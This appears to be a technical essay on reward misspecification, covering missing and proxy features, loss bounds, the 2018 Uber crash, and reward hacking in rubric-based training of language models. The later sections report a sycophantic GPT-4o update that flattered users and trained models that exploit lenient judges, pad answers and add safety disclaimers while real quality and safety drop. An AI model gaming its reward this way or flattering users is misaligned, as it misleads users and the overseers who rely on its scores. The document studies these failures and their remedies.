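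A wrong model doesn't always make a robot overconfident. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied robots that are wrong about which options a person had, which is a different fault from a missing feature. Some mistakes made the robot too confident and others made it too uncertain. In one example, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and so walked through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. It drew badly wrong conclusions, yet was less certain than it would have been with the correct assumption. Low confidence can therefore accompany such an error, but it doesn't show the cause, because too little data also lowers confidence.

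### Why the usual checks find nothing

Developers normally check the fit on the training data first. In the laptop example, the only signs of trouble are the two situations in which the laptop and the person don't go together. Each collides with 49 other situations. But to a developer they look like two labelling mistakes in a hundred, which would be an ordinary error rate. When Tien and colleagues simulated a slightly unreliable rater, 2.7% to 2.9% of the labels were wrong.

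Testing on held-out data is meant to catch a model that has merely memorised its training examples. But if the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, the person is still sitting at the laptop in nearly all the examples, so the expected accuracy is again 98%. A larger test set from that source would only measure the 98% more precisely.

A model can even score better on such a test and lead to worse behaviour. In the reaching task, increasing the training data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised accuracy on unseen pairs from 93.9% to 96.6%. The success rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In another comparison, models trained on more data had a higher validation accuracy (99.5% versus 98.5%) but led to worse behaviour.

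Developers learn a reward because they don't have the true one, so they can't measure the difference between the two. Tien and colleagues did have the true reward, and they measured it against the learned one with EPIC, a distance that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent. In the feeding task, the learned reward's distance from the true one on the training data was 0.684 when the food was hidden and 0.165 when it was visible. With the true reward, the fault was therefore detectable before the robot acted on the learned one.

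Posterior confidence adds little because it only compares the candidates with each other. The remaining check is human review, in which someone reads the list of features and weights and judges whether they make sense. A large penalty for carrying coffee near a laptop would seem reasonable to a reviewer. To catch the failure, they would have to notice that the list lacks the distance to the person, and they have no reason to look for it when the fit is good.

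A model can also misuse a feature that has a sensible name, and the name can hide the mistake. In the original feeding task, one input was the difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which clearly matters. But the learned reward used the signed difference instead of its size. Almost all the training motions approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference and its size change together. When the robot maximised this reward, it moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and beyond.

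Watching the system perform its task is a better test, but it only covers requirements that come into play during that task. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) describes a method that infers another agent's reward from its behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers fixed three weights at 1 when the true values were 8, 3 and 8. Performance hardly changed, because these features varied so little in the data that the method was already ignoring them. The error was harmless in that test, but the result doesn't show how the method would perform where those features vary more.

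### When the failure is visible

The laptop example passes these checks because the proxy is so good. If the two features agreed less often in the training data, the fit would be visibly worse:

| Situations in which they agree | Weight on laptop feature | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 of 100 | −0.96 | 0.92 | 98% |
| 90 of 100 | −0.80 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 80 of 100 | −0.60 | 0.36 | 80% |
| 50 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

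The failure is easiest to notice when none of the system's features is a proxy for the new requirement, because the features then explain nothing about it. A missing feature is most likely to go unnoticed in testing when the existing features provide a good proxy, and the system then fails in cases where the proxy and the requirement differ.

Even a poor fit can be mistaken for human error. Models of human feedback usually include a parameter for how noisy the person is, so a robot can account for corrections its features can't express by treating the person as more erratic. A correction that the features can't express and a correction made by mistake both lead to the same low score.

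Freedman and colleagues point out that if a robot observes a person making a choice that its model rules out, this immediately proves the model wrong, and the robot should fall back on a safe default. A model that gives every action at least a tiny probability can never be proven wrong this way. The models of noisy choice used throughout this field do this, at least for the options they include.

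Requiring the robot to find weights that fit all 100 labels exactly can also give a warning, because no such weights exist. Developers rarely require this, since a few real labelling mistakes would make the problem unsolvable even with a complete set of features.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk where she was crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the driving system had computed.

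The system classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the past positions. It gave no goal to objects classed as "other" or to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
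|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

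Uber's self-driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. NTSB investigators found that its design did not include "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Yet it reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

Part of this case closely matches the mechanism. The system kept choosing from its existing classes and goals, and it had no output for an object that fitted none of them. It also discarded the object's past positions whenever the class changed. Just after a change, a woman walking across the road and a stationary object in the same place could therefore give the path predictor identical inputs, even though only the woman was about to enter the car's lane.

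Other parts match less well. The report describes no learned weight on a proxy feature. The system could also predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and could use their measured speed. The sensors therefore provided the information, but the design discarded it. The people involved also knew of the risk, since Uber's operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing this way and their training covered it.

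The missing goal was only one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It found that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

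After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals and to keep an object's past positions when its class changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

### The 2025 GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

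OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are often useful, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

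This makes the training fault look more like a wrong weight than a missing feature. If the main signal had been restraining sycophancy, it must have responded to sycophancy in some way, and giving it more weight might have been enough to correct the fault. OpenAI doesn't publish the signals or their weights, so outsiders can't test this.

The release checks are a much better match. OpenAI's pre-release evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the new model. But none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Two versions of the model could get the same scores while differing greatly in how much they flattered people, and reweighting those scores would not have separated them. User approval was misleading here, because a more flattering model could score higher on it.

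OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and the company had discussed the risk for some time, but it had no measurement of it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the users in the test had responded well. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy to its release evaluations and will block a release over concerns like those of its testers, even when the measured results look good.

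## How much harm can a missing feature do?

The harm from a missing feature can range from none to the loss of all the reward a robot could have earned. Much of the theory relates this loss to the approximation gap, which is the largest difference between the true requirement and the closest match the features can express.

### A bound on the loss

Successor features are stored totals of each feature under a robot's old policies. Barreto and colleagues originally guaranteed their performance on a new task only if its reward lies inside the span. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extended the guarantee to every reward. If the robot always takes the action with the highest estimated value under any stored policy, then

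loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · (approximation gap + distance to the nearest known task + ε).

The loss is the largest shortfall from the best possible policy, over all situations and first actions. The discount factor γ is a number below 1, so a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as γ¹⁰. The second term is the distance between the features' best approximation of the reward and the closest task the robot has already solved, and ε is the largest error in the robot's value estimates.

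The factor 2/(1 − γ) comes from adding up the reward errors over time. If the fitted reward is wrong by at most g at each step, the value of a policy is wrong by at most g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ). The robot can underrate the best policy and overrate the one it chooses, each by up to this amount, which gives the 2.

With γ = 0.99, the factor is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward under any policy is at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A gap of 0.1 then allows a loss of 20, even if the robot has already solved the nearest task and makes no estimation errors. Solving more tasks and training for longer can reduce the other two terms, but the gap stays the same unless the features change.

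Barreto and colleagues' conclusion that performance should "degrade gracefully" as a reward moves away from the span is reasonable for small gaps. But the gap can be large even when the features contain all the relevant information. Suppose the cup should stay near height 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward is exp(−(height − 5)²), which is 1 in the middle and almost 0 at both ends. The straight line that fits this reward best is flat at 0.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the bound allows a loss of 100 out of 100.

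*Successor Feature Representations* (Reinke and Alameda-Pineda, 2021) removes this kind of gap. The robot stores how often each combination of feature values will occur instead of each feature's total. This lets it evaluate an old policy under any function of the features, but it doesn't help with collisions.

In practice, the error can also be larger than the gap. The gap is calculated for the weights with the smallest worst-case error. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, describes the usual procedure as a least-squares fit to the training data. Situations that are rare in those data have little influence on the weights, so the fit can be much worse there.

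Ollivier also worked out which features give the best average performance on random rewards when policies stay close to a reference policy. If the environment is deterministic and γ is close to 1, these features capture long-range patterns in the reward. A penalty that applies only within a few centimetres of a person is a short-range pattern, so a small number of these features would probably express it badly.

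All of this assumes that only the reward changes. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) also covers changes in how the environment responds to the robot's actions, by adding two terms to the bound.

### What a collision does to the bound

Suppose two situations, s and s′, have the same features, but their rewards under the new requirement differ by Δ. Any model over the features gives both the same value c. The errors |r(s) − c| and |r(s′) − c| add up to at least Δ, so the larger is at least Δ/2. The approximation gap is therefore at least Δ/2, however complicated the model is.

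Putting this into the bound gives a gap term of at least

2/(1 − γ) · Δ/2 = Δ/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 1/(1 − γ). A collision of size Δ can therefore cause a loss of at least a fraction Δ of that range, whatever γ is. If Δ = 1, the loss can equal the whole range, so no return above 0 is guaranteed.

The loss can be this large. Suppose a robot chooses at every step between two actions with identical features, one with a reward of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The best fit using those features gives both actions 0.5. If the robot always picks the worse one, it loses 0.2 per step, for a discounted total of 20 when γ = 0.99. Picking at random would lose 10 on average.

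But the bound assumes that the collision matters at every step. If a collision with Δ = 1 comes up only once, ten steps into a run, the loss is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.9 out of a possible 100. This number can be misleading for a safety requirement, because a scald counts as no worse than one wasted step. If a scald is as bad as 50 wasted steps and still counts as a loss of 1, an ordinary step can earn at most 1/50 = 0.02, and a whole run at most 2. The same loss of 0.9 is then almost half of what a perfect run could earn.

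### Learning by trial and error

So far, the robot has acted on a fitted reward, but it could also keep observing the true reward. Researchers use bandit problems to study whether this would eventually correct its mistakes. In these problems, a learner repeatedly picks one of k actions and receives a noisy reward. Its regret after n rounds is the total reward it has lost by not always picking the best action. If regret grows in proportion to n, the learner keeps losing the same amount per round on average, however long it plays.

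In a linear bandit, each action has d known features and the learner assumes that its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Good algorithms then have a regret of about d√n, which doesn't depend on the number of actions. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved that every algorithm this efficient fails on some problem in which just one action departs from the linear model. The argument is as follows:

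1. Take a problem with about √n actions whose rewards fit the model exactly.
2. An efficient algorithm makes only about √n inferior choices in total, so there is at least one inferior action that it tries only a handful of times. With 10,000 rounds and 100 actions, for example, this is roughly one try per inferior action.
3. Raise the reward of that action until it is the best one.
4. The rewards of all other actions are unchanged, so the algorithm still hardly ever tries it, and its regret grows in proportion to n.

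The features save time by letting the learner rule out actions it has barely tried. That is also why it never finds the exception.

Ghosh and colleagues show that OFUL, a leading algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward, can fail with only two actions. Suppose each action has a single feature, with values 1 and 2, and their true rewards are −2 and −1. Fitting the first action alone gives a weight of −2, and fitting the second alone gives −0.5. Any mixture of these weights is negative, so the model always ranks the first action higher. The learner therefore chooses the first action almost every time, which earns 1 less per round than the second would.

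One proposal is to test the linear model first, by checking whether the rewards of d actions predict the reward of another, where d is the number of features. If they don't, the learner ignores the features and treats every action separately. With k actions and n rounds, regret then grows as √(kn) instead of d√n. For 10 features, 1,000 actions and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 instead of 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms. The test is suited to errors that affect many actions, and would probably miss an error that affects only one.

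### Why the gap grows with the number of features

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, measured how the loss depends on the approximation gap, which they call ε. If the best and worst rewards differ by at most 1, their algorithm has

regret ≤ C · [√(dn log(nk)) + εn√d log n],

where C is a constant. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of the gap. The factor log n in the second term disappears if the learner knows ε. The following table shows both terms per round in that case, with C left out, for 1,000 actions, 25 features and a gap of 0.01.

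| Rounds | Cost of learning, per round | Cost of the gap, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.201 | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 0.023 | 0.05 |
| 100 million | 0.003 | 0.05 |

The loss from learning almost vanishes, while the loss from the gap stays at 0.05 per round, which is five times the gap because √25 = 5.

The factor √d appears because the learner predicts untested actions from tested ones. Suppose it tests 25 actions, each with the value 1 on a different feature and 0 on the others, and uses each result as the weight of that feature. It then predicts the reward of an untested action that has the value 0.2 on all 25 features. If every test result is 0.01 too high, the prediction is too high by 25 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.05. With more features, more small errors can add up in the same direction. A 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz implies that the learner can always choose its tests so that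 these errors grow by a factor of at most √d.

For some sets of features, a much better result would take an impractical number of tests. Lattimore and colleagues use an argument by Du and colleagues in which one action has a reward of 1 and all others have 0. With enough features, an enormous number of actions can have feature vectors nearly at right angles to each other. Using the best action's feature vector as the weights predicts exactly 1 for that action and almost 0 for every other, so the gap between predicted and true rewards is small. But a learner still has to try about half the actions on average to find the best one.

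To get within δ of the best reward, the learner may need at least

½ · exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

tests. With 1,000 features and δ = 2ε, that is about 18 trillion. If the learner accepts a shortfall slightly above 2ε(1 + √(2d)), about 4d log log d + 16 tests are enough when there is no noise. With 25 features and a gap of 0.01, this means 133 tests for a shortfall of about 0.16.

Ordinary prediction doesn't have this problem. If the test cases come from the same source as the training data, the average squared error is roughly d/n + ε², so the number of features doesn't multiply the gap. The extra factor appears when the learner chooses its own actions and needs accurate predictions for all of them.

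The loss can be even larger in longer tasks, where it can reach a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)². Here ε is the largest error, across all policies, in the best weighted-sum approximation of a policy's value. With γ = 0.99, 25 features and ε = 0.01, the loss can reach 500 times the constant, although returns can't exceed 100. Lattimore and colleagues believe that the factor 1/(1 − γ)² can't be improved.

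### Large errors that do no harm

These are worst cases. A robot can estimate rewards very badly and still behave perfectly, as long as its estimate for the best action is the highest. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) gives an example with two actions whose true rewards are 20 and 18 and whose single features are 3 and 1. The weight that minimizes the larger error is 9.5, which predicts rewards of 28.5 and 9.5. Both predictions are off by 8.5, more than four times the difference between the true rewards, but the better action still ranks first.

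Yet the learner always chooses correctly. Fitting the first action alone gives a weight of 20/3 ≈ 6.7, and fitting the second alone gives 18. Least squares produces a weighted average of these two weights, however often the learner has tried each action. The fitted weight is therefore positive, and the model ranks the first action higher.

Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of problems with this property the robust region. One can check whether a problem with d features belongs to it by taking each group of d actions whose features determine a unique set of weights, and calculating the weights that fit their rewards exactly. The problem is in the robust region if and only if all these exact fits rank the truly best action first. This is enough because every least-squares estimate is a weighted average of the exact fits, and an average of weights that all rank the same action first also ranks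 that action first.

If a problem lies inside the region rather than on its edge, two standard algorithms have regret that grows only as √n, regardless of the gap. One is LinUCB, which resembles OFUL. The other picks the action that looks best, except that in round t it chooses at random with probability 1/√t.

The region can be large, but a trivial change can also move a problem out of it. If both rewards in the example fall by 30, to −10 and −12, the first action is still better by 2. But the two weights are now −3.3 and −12, so the model always ranks the second action higher.

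A collision between the best action and a worse one also puts a problem outside the region, because no weights can rank one above the other. Collisions among the worse actions can be harmless. For example, if the cup robot's best path already runs far from where people sit, it may not matter that the robot's features don't show which of the other paths come close to someone.

Safety requirements often matter because they change which action is best, so a robot can't count on being in the robust region. Staying in that region is also harder when situations vary, because in Banerjee and Gopalan's version for changing situations, the same weights must rank the right action first in every situation. A robot working around people who move would have to meet this condition for every place they might stand.

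### When better optimisation makes things worse

The bounds above limit the loss because rewards have a limited range. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) drop that restriction and ask when an incomplete reward leads to unlimited harm. In their model, a state consists of L attributes, and a person's true utility U increases with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also increases with each attribute. The robot's reward depends on only J of the L attributes, and the robot keeps changing the state to maximize this reward.

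Suppose a household robot divides its time between tidying (s₁) and taking care around people (s₂). Zero is the usual level of each, and the budget is s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The robot's reward counts only tidying, but the person's utility is 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), so each extra unit of tidying or care is worth less to the person than the one before.

| Tidying s₁ | Care s₂ | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1.1 |
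| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | −18.1 |
| 5 | −5 | −146.4 |

The robot moves down the table. At first this helps, because the house was untidy. After that, each extra bit of tidying does more harm through lost care than it does good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot maximising any incomplete reward eventually brings utility down to a given level u or below, whatever algorithm it uses, if two conditions hold. First, for every u, the possible states with a utility of at least u must form a compact set, which loosely means that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If the compactness condition fails, there is an incomplete reward that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

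The main part of the proof has three steps:

1. Call a state acceptable if its utility is at least u. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest robot reward.
2. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts. This raises its reward above that of every acceptable state.
3. A robot that pushes its reward towards the maximum must therefore leave the acceptable states. If its reward settles at the maximum, it never returns.

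### Which assumptions carry the result?

The tidying example depends on diminishing returns. If the utility were 2s₁ + s₂, with the same budget, one unit of tidying would always be worth two units of care. Utility would then rise forever as the robot gave up care, even though its reward would be just as incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem holds if the utility gained per unit of resource falls towards zero as an attribute grows, utility and cost are each a sum of separate terms for the attributes, and the cost of an extra unit never becomes negligible.

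Harm can be unlimited only if utility also has no lower limit. For example, if care can't fall below −1, utility can't fall below −1.1. The cup robot has a limit of this kind, because the distance between the cup and a person can't fall below zero. A weaker theorem still holds in such cases. If the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

Both theorems assume that giving up an omitted attribute always frees resources for the others. In a real kitchen, whether it does depends on where people are. Carrying the cup closer to someone saves the arm effort if they stand near the shortest path, but not if they are on the other side of the room.

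Finally, the harm occurs only if the robot fully optimises its incomplete reward. If it stops tidying when s₁ reaches 0, optimising that reward has only been beneficial.

### Two remedies

One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to keep every omitted attribute at its starting value. If the reward equals the true utility with those attributes held fixed, any increase in reward is an equal increase in utility. In the tidying example, this prevents both the harm and the benefit, since the robot can't tidy more without taking time away from care. It could still trade off several attributes against each other if the reward included them. This is hard in practice because the robot must avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has listed. If it has no feature for the distance to a person, it can't check whether it is keeping that distance constant.

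The other remedy is to let a person update the reward regularly. This requires Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to assume that the robot lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps the attributes in the reward. Without that assumption, the robot could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately.

The person puts the J most sensitive attributes in the reward, meaning those that add the most utility per unit of resource. Every increase in reward then also increases utility, as long as the state stays close to where it started. The person must choose again before the state moves too far. In the tidying example, the sensitivities at the start are e ≈ 2.7 for tidying and 1/e ≈ 0.4 for care, so tidying goes into the reward. At s₁ = 0, both sensitivities are 1, so the person should stop the robot.

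If U is concave and C is convex, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the reward includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot keeps all the others constant.

In the model, the reward can hold only J attributes at a time, and the interactive remedy works around this limit by letting the person choose any of the L attributes at each update. But if the robot has no feature for its distance to a person, no update can add that distance to the reward. The person can still switch the robot off when they see it coming too close.

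### How much information does a safe reward need?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without listing attributes. They ask how much information about the designer's true reward a fixed substitute reward must contain to keep a very capable agent safe. An agent that acts without any information is useless but mostly harmless, while one that skilfully maximises an unrelated reward can do much worse. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold V† between the values these two agents achieve.

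Under their assumptions, avoiding catastrophe requires at least

(1/p) · K(V†, q) bits.

Here q is the average true reward from maximising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation, and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V† and q. p is the chance that a capable agent can bring about the easiest outcome if it tries, averaged over the environments it might face.

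With V† = 0.5 and q = 0.01, K is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photographs. If p is one in a trillion, the reward needs about 290 gigabytes. So the result is alarming only if p is extremely small or q is extremely close to zero. Marklund and colleagues argue that p is tiny for an agent that runs a company's software, because any specific sequence of future events is very unlikely to be achievable, but they don't measure it.

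For comparison, three weights stored as 32-bit numbers hold at most 96 bits. The choice of features adds information, since a designer who includes the distance to a laptop has already shown that laptops matter.

The theorem treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so an agent that learns it is bad to spill coffee on one person learns nothing about spilling it on another. This is a strong assumption, because features are useful when they let a system apply what it has learned to new cases. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes in the same known group have equal rewards, and argue that the requirement can remain just as large. Their argument assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally achievable.

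They also find that limiting how much the agent optimises can help. However little information the reward contains, some combination of reward and limit lets the agent do better than one acting without information, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in practice. This matches the tidying robot, which did only good until s₁ reached 0. But the theorem proves only that a suitable limit exists, and a designer who doesn't know the true reward still has to find it.

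## Do rubrics written in plain language avoid the problem?

A plain-language rubric solves part of the problem because it is easier to extend than a robot's list of features: anyone can add a criterion by writing a sentence. But somebody still has to think of the criterion, and the judge model has to apply it correctly. In experiments published in 2026, both steps went wrong.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

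In rubric-based reinforcement learning, every prompt has its own rubric. The language model writes several responses to the prompt, and a judge model decides, for each response, which criteria hold. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the score as

R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|

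where gₖ is 1 if the judge decides that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. A positive weight marks something the response should contain, and a negative weight marks something it should avoid. The score always lies between 0 and 1.

For a negative weight, |w|(1 − g) equals |w| + wg. The score is therefore a weighted sum of the verdicts plus a constant, divided by a fixed total, which makes it a linear reward whose features are the judge's verdicts.

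Suppose a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever. The rubric and responses here are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek emergency care | 8 | yes | no | yes |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 4 | no | yes | no |
| Suggests fluids | 4 | no | yes | no |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | no | no | no |
| Score | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

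Response C is the same as A except that it also recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol. A and C form a collision, so no weights on the existing criteria can separate them. But a developer can add the criterion "Gives a dangerous dose of any medicine" with weight −8, which changes the scores to 0.71 for A and 0.43 for C. The judge has to know which doses are dangerous for a baby, but nobody has to write code or install a sensor.

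The new sentence extends the feature basis only for this prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training set has 12,519 prompts, so a developer would have to add the sentence to each rubric where it might matter or write one general enough for every rubric.

### Criteria that the judge misapplies

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In each domain, they used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B as a stronger judge in another. They also had a panel of three frontier models grade the responses against the same rubrics, so any difference in score came from the judges.

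Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and measured the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements that the response never made, or gave credit for a related topic.

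Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for such errors by taking 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and removing everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Loose wording contributes to this. For example, if a criterion is worded "considers the patient's location" but is meant to require "asks for the patient's location", a response that only mentions regional differences can earn the credit.

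These criteria are in the feature basis, but the judge's verdicts don't measure what the criteria describe. Better judges and clearer wording can reduce this mismatch. Another approach is to make the errors harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for the science model fell 21.5 points from its peak during training. With about half the criteria left out, it fell 16.4 points.

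Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and could show when to stop training. But it only measures how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal a criterion missing from the rubric.

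### Requirements that the rubric leaves out

To test whether a well-applied rubric is enough, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the base model (the same model before this training). The panel compared the two models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it.

With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same panel preferred the base model on 78.4%. The ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

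| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

All four runs showed this pattern. A stronger training judge reduced the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

Even without the rubric, the panel had instructions to rate those five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a feature base specific to each prompt with a general one.

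The instructions also left the panel to decide how much each quality should count overall. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* that a list of criteria doesn't determine a winner when the criteria conflict and nobody has said how to trade them off. They told six open-weight models which response was better on each criterion and instructed them not to pick a winner in such conflicts. The models still picked one in 9% to 81% of 1,345 cases, so a judge's overall preference can depend on weights that nobody specified.

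Only quite lopsided weights would change the result. If the other four qualities count equally, completeness needs about 54% of the total weight before the trained model comes out ahead. The larger uncertainties are that no people rated these pairs and that Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once.

### Why rubrics mostly list what to include

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the 12,956 criteria in 500 of these rubrics by what the judge must check. The last two columns show the share of credit earned before and after training.

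| Criteria | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains particular facts or topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% |
| Contains a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All that reward presence** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Is free of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specific | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
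| **All that reward absence** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Desired content is easier to list than possible errors because whoever writes a rubric can read a good answer and write down what is in it. An answer about a baby's fever should cover perhaps ten points, but it can go wrong in thousands of ways, many of which a good answer would not bring to mind. Ruling out errors is also harder for the judge, which has to verify every sentence, whereas it can credit a mention of fluids after finding one passage.

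If every criterion rewards including something and the judge applies it literally, adding text can never lower the score. The trained model's answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims rose too. For a given prompt, answers that earned more credit for including things tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was not higher. The extra errors may therefore come mostly from saying more, although these correlations don't prove it. Like the tidying robot whose reward left out care around people, the model lost qualities that counted for little or nothing in its reward.

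Many safety requirements are prohibitions, such as not reassuring someone who needs an ambulance. But the easiest way to put safety into a rubric is to give credit for a sentence that safe answers tend to contain, such as advice to see a doctor. Such a disclaimer is a proxy feature, because a model can add it to any answer, including a dangerous one. During training, credit for safety disclaimers more than doubled, while rated safety fell from 5.76 to 5.61.

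### Is the weighted sum to blame?

Response B in the fever example never explains when to seek emergency care, but it makes up the lost points with advice on thermometers and fluids. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues found to this kind of compensation. The paper's main experiment trained Qwen3-4B and used rubrics from the same medical collection.

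After training, the model's coverage of prompt-specific medical criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness, measured by separate criteria written by physicians, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't buried in text.

The researchers then changed the reward in several ways. In the grouped versions, each rubric has two to five groups of criteria, and a group earns credit only if all its criteria are met.

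| Reward used in training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |
| Grouped and rewritten, with failure conditions | 36.8 |
| Weighted sum plus one criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 |
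| Grouped and rewritten, plus that criterion | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss, while shorter answers and new weights recovered almost nothing. This suggests a fault like the one in Objectworld, where the features were sufficient but a weighted sum was the wrong way to combine them. Requiring all criteria in a group to hold is equivalent to multiplying their verdicts, which a weighted sum can't do.

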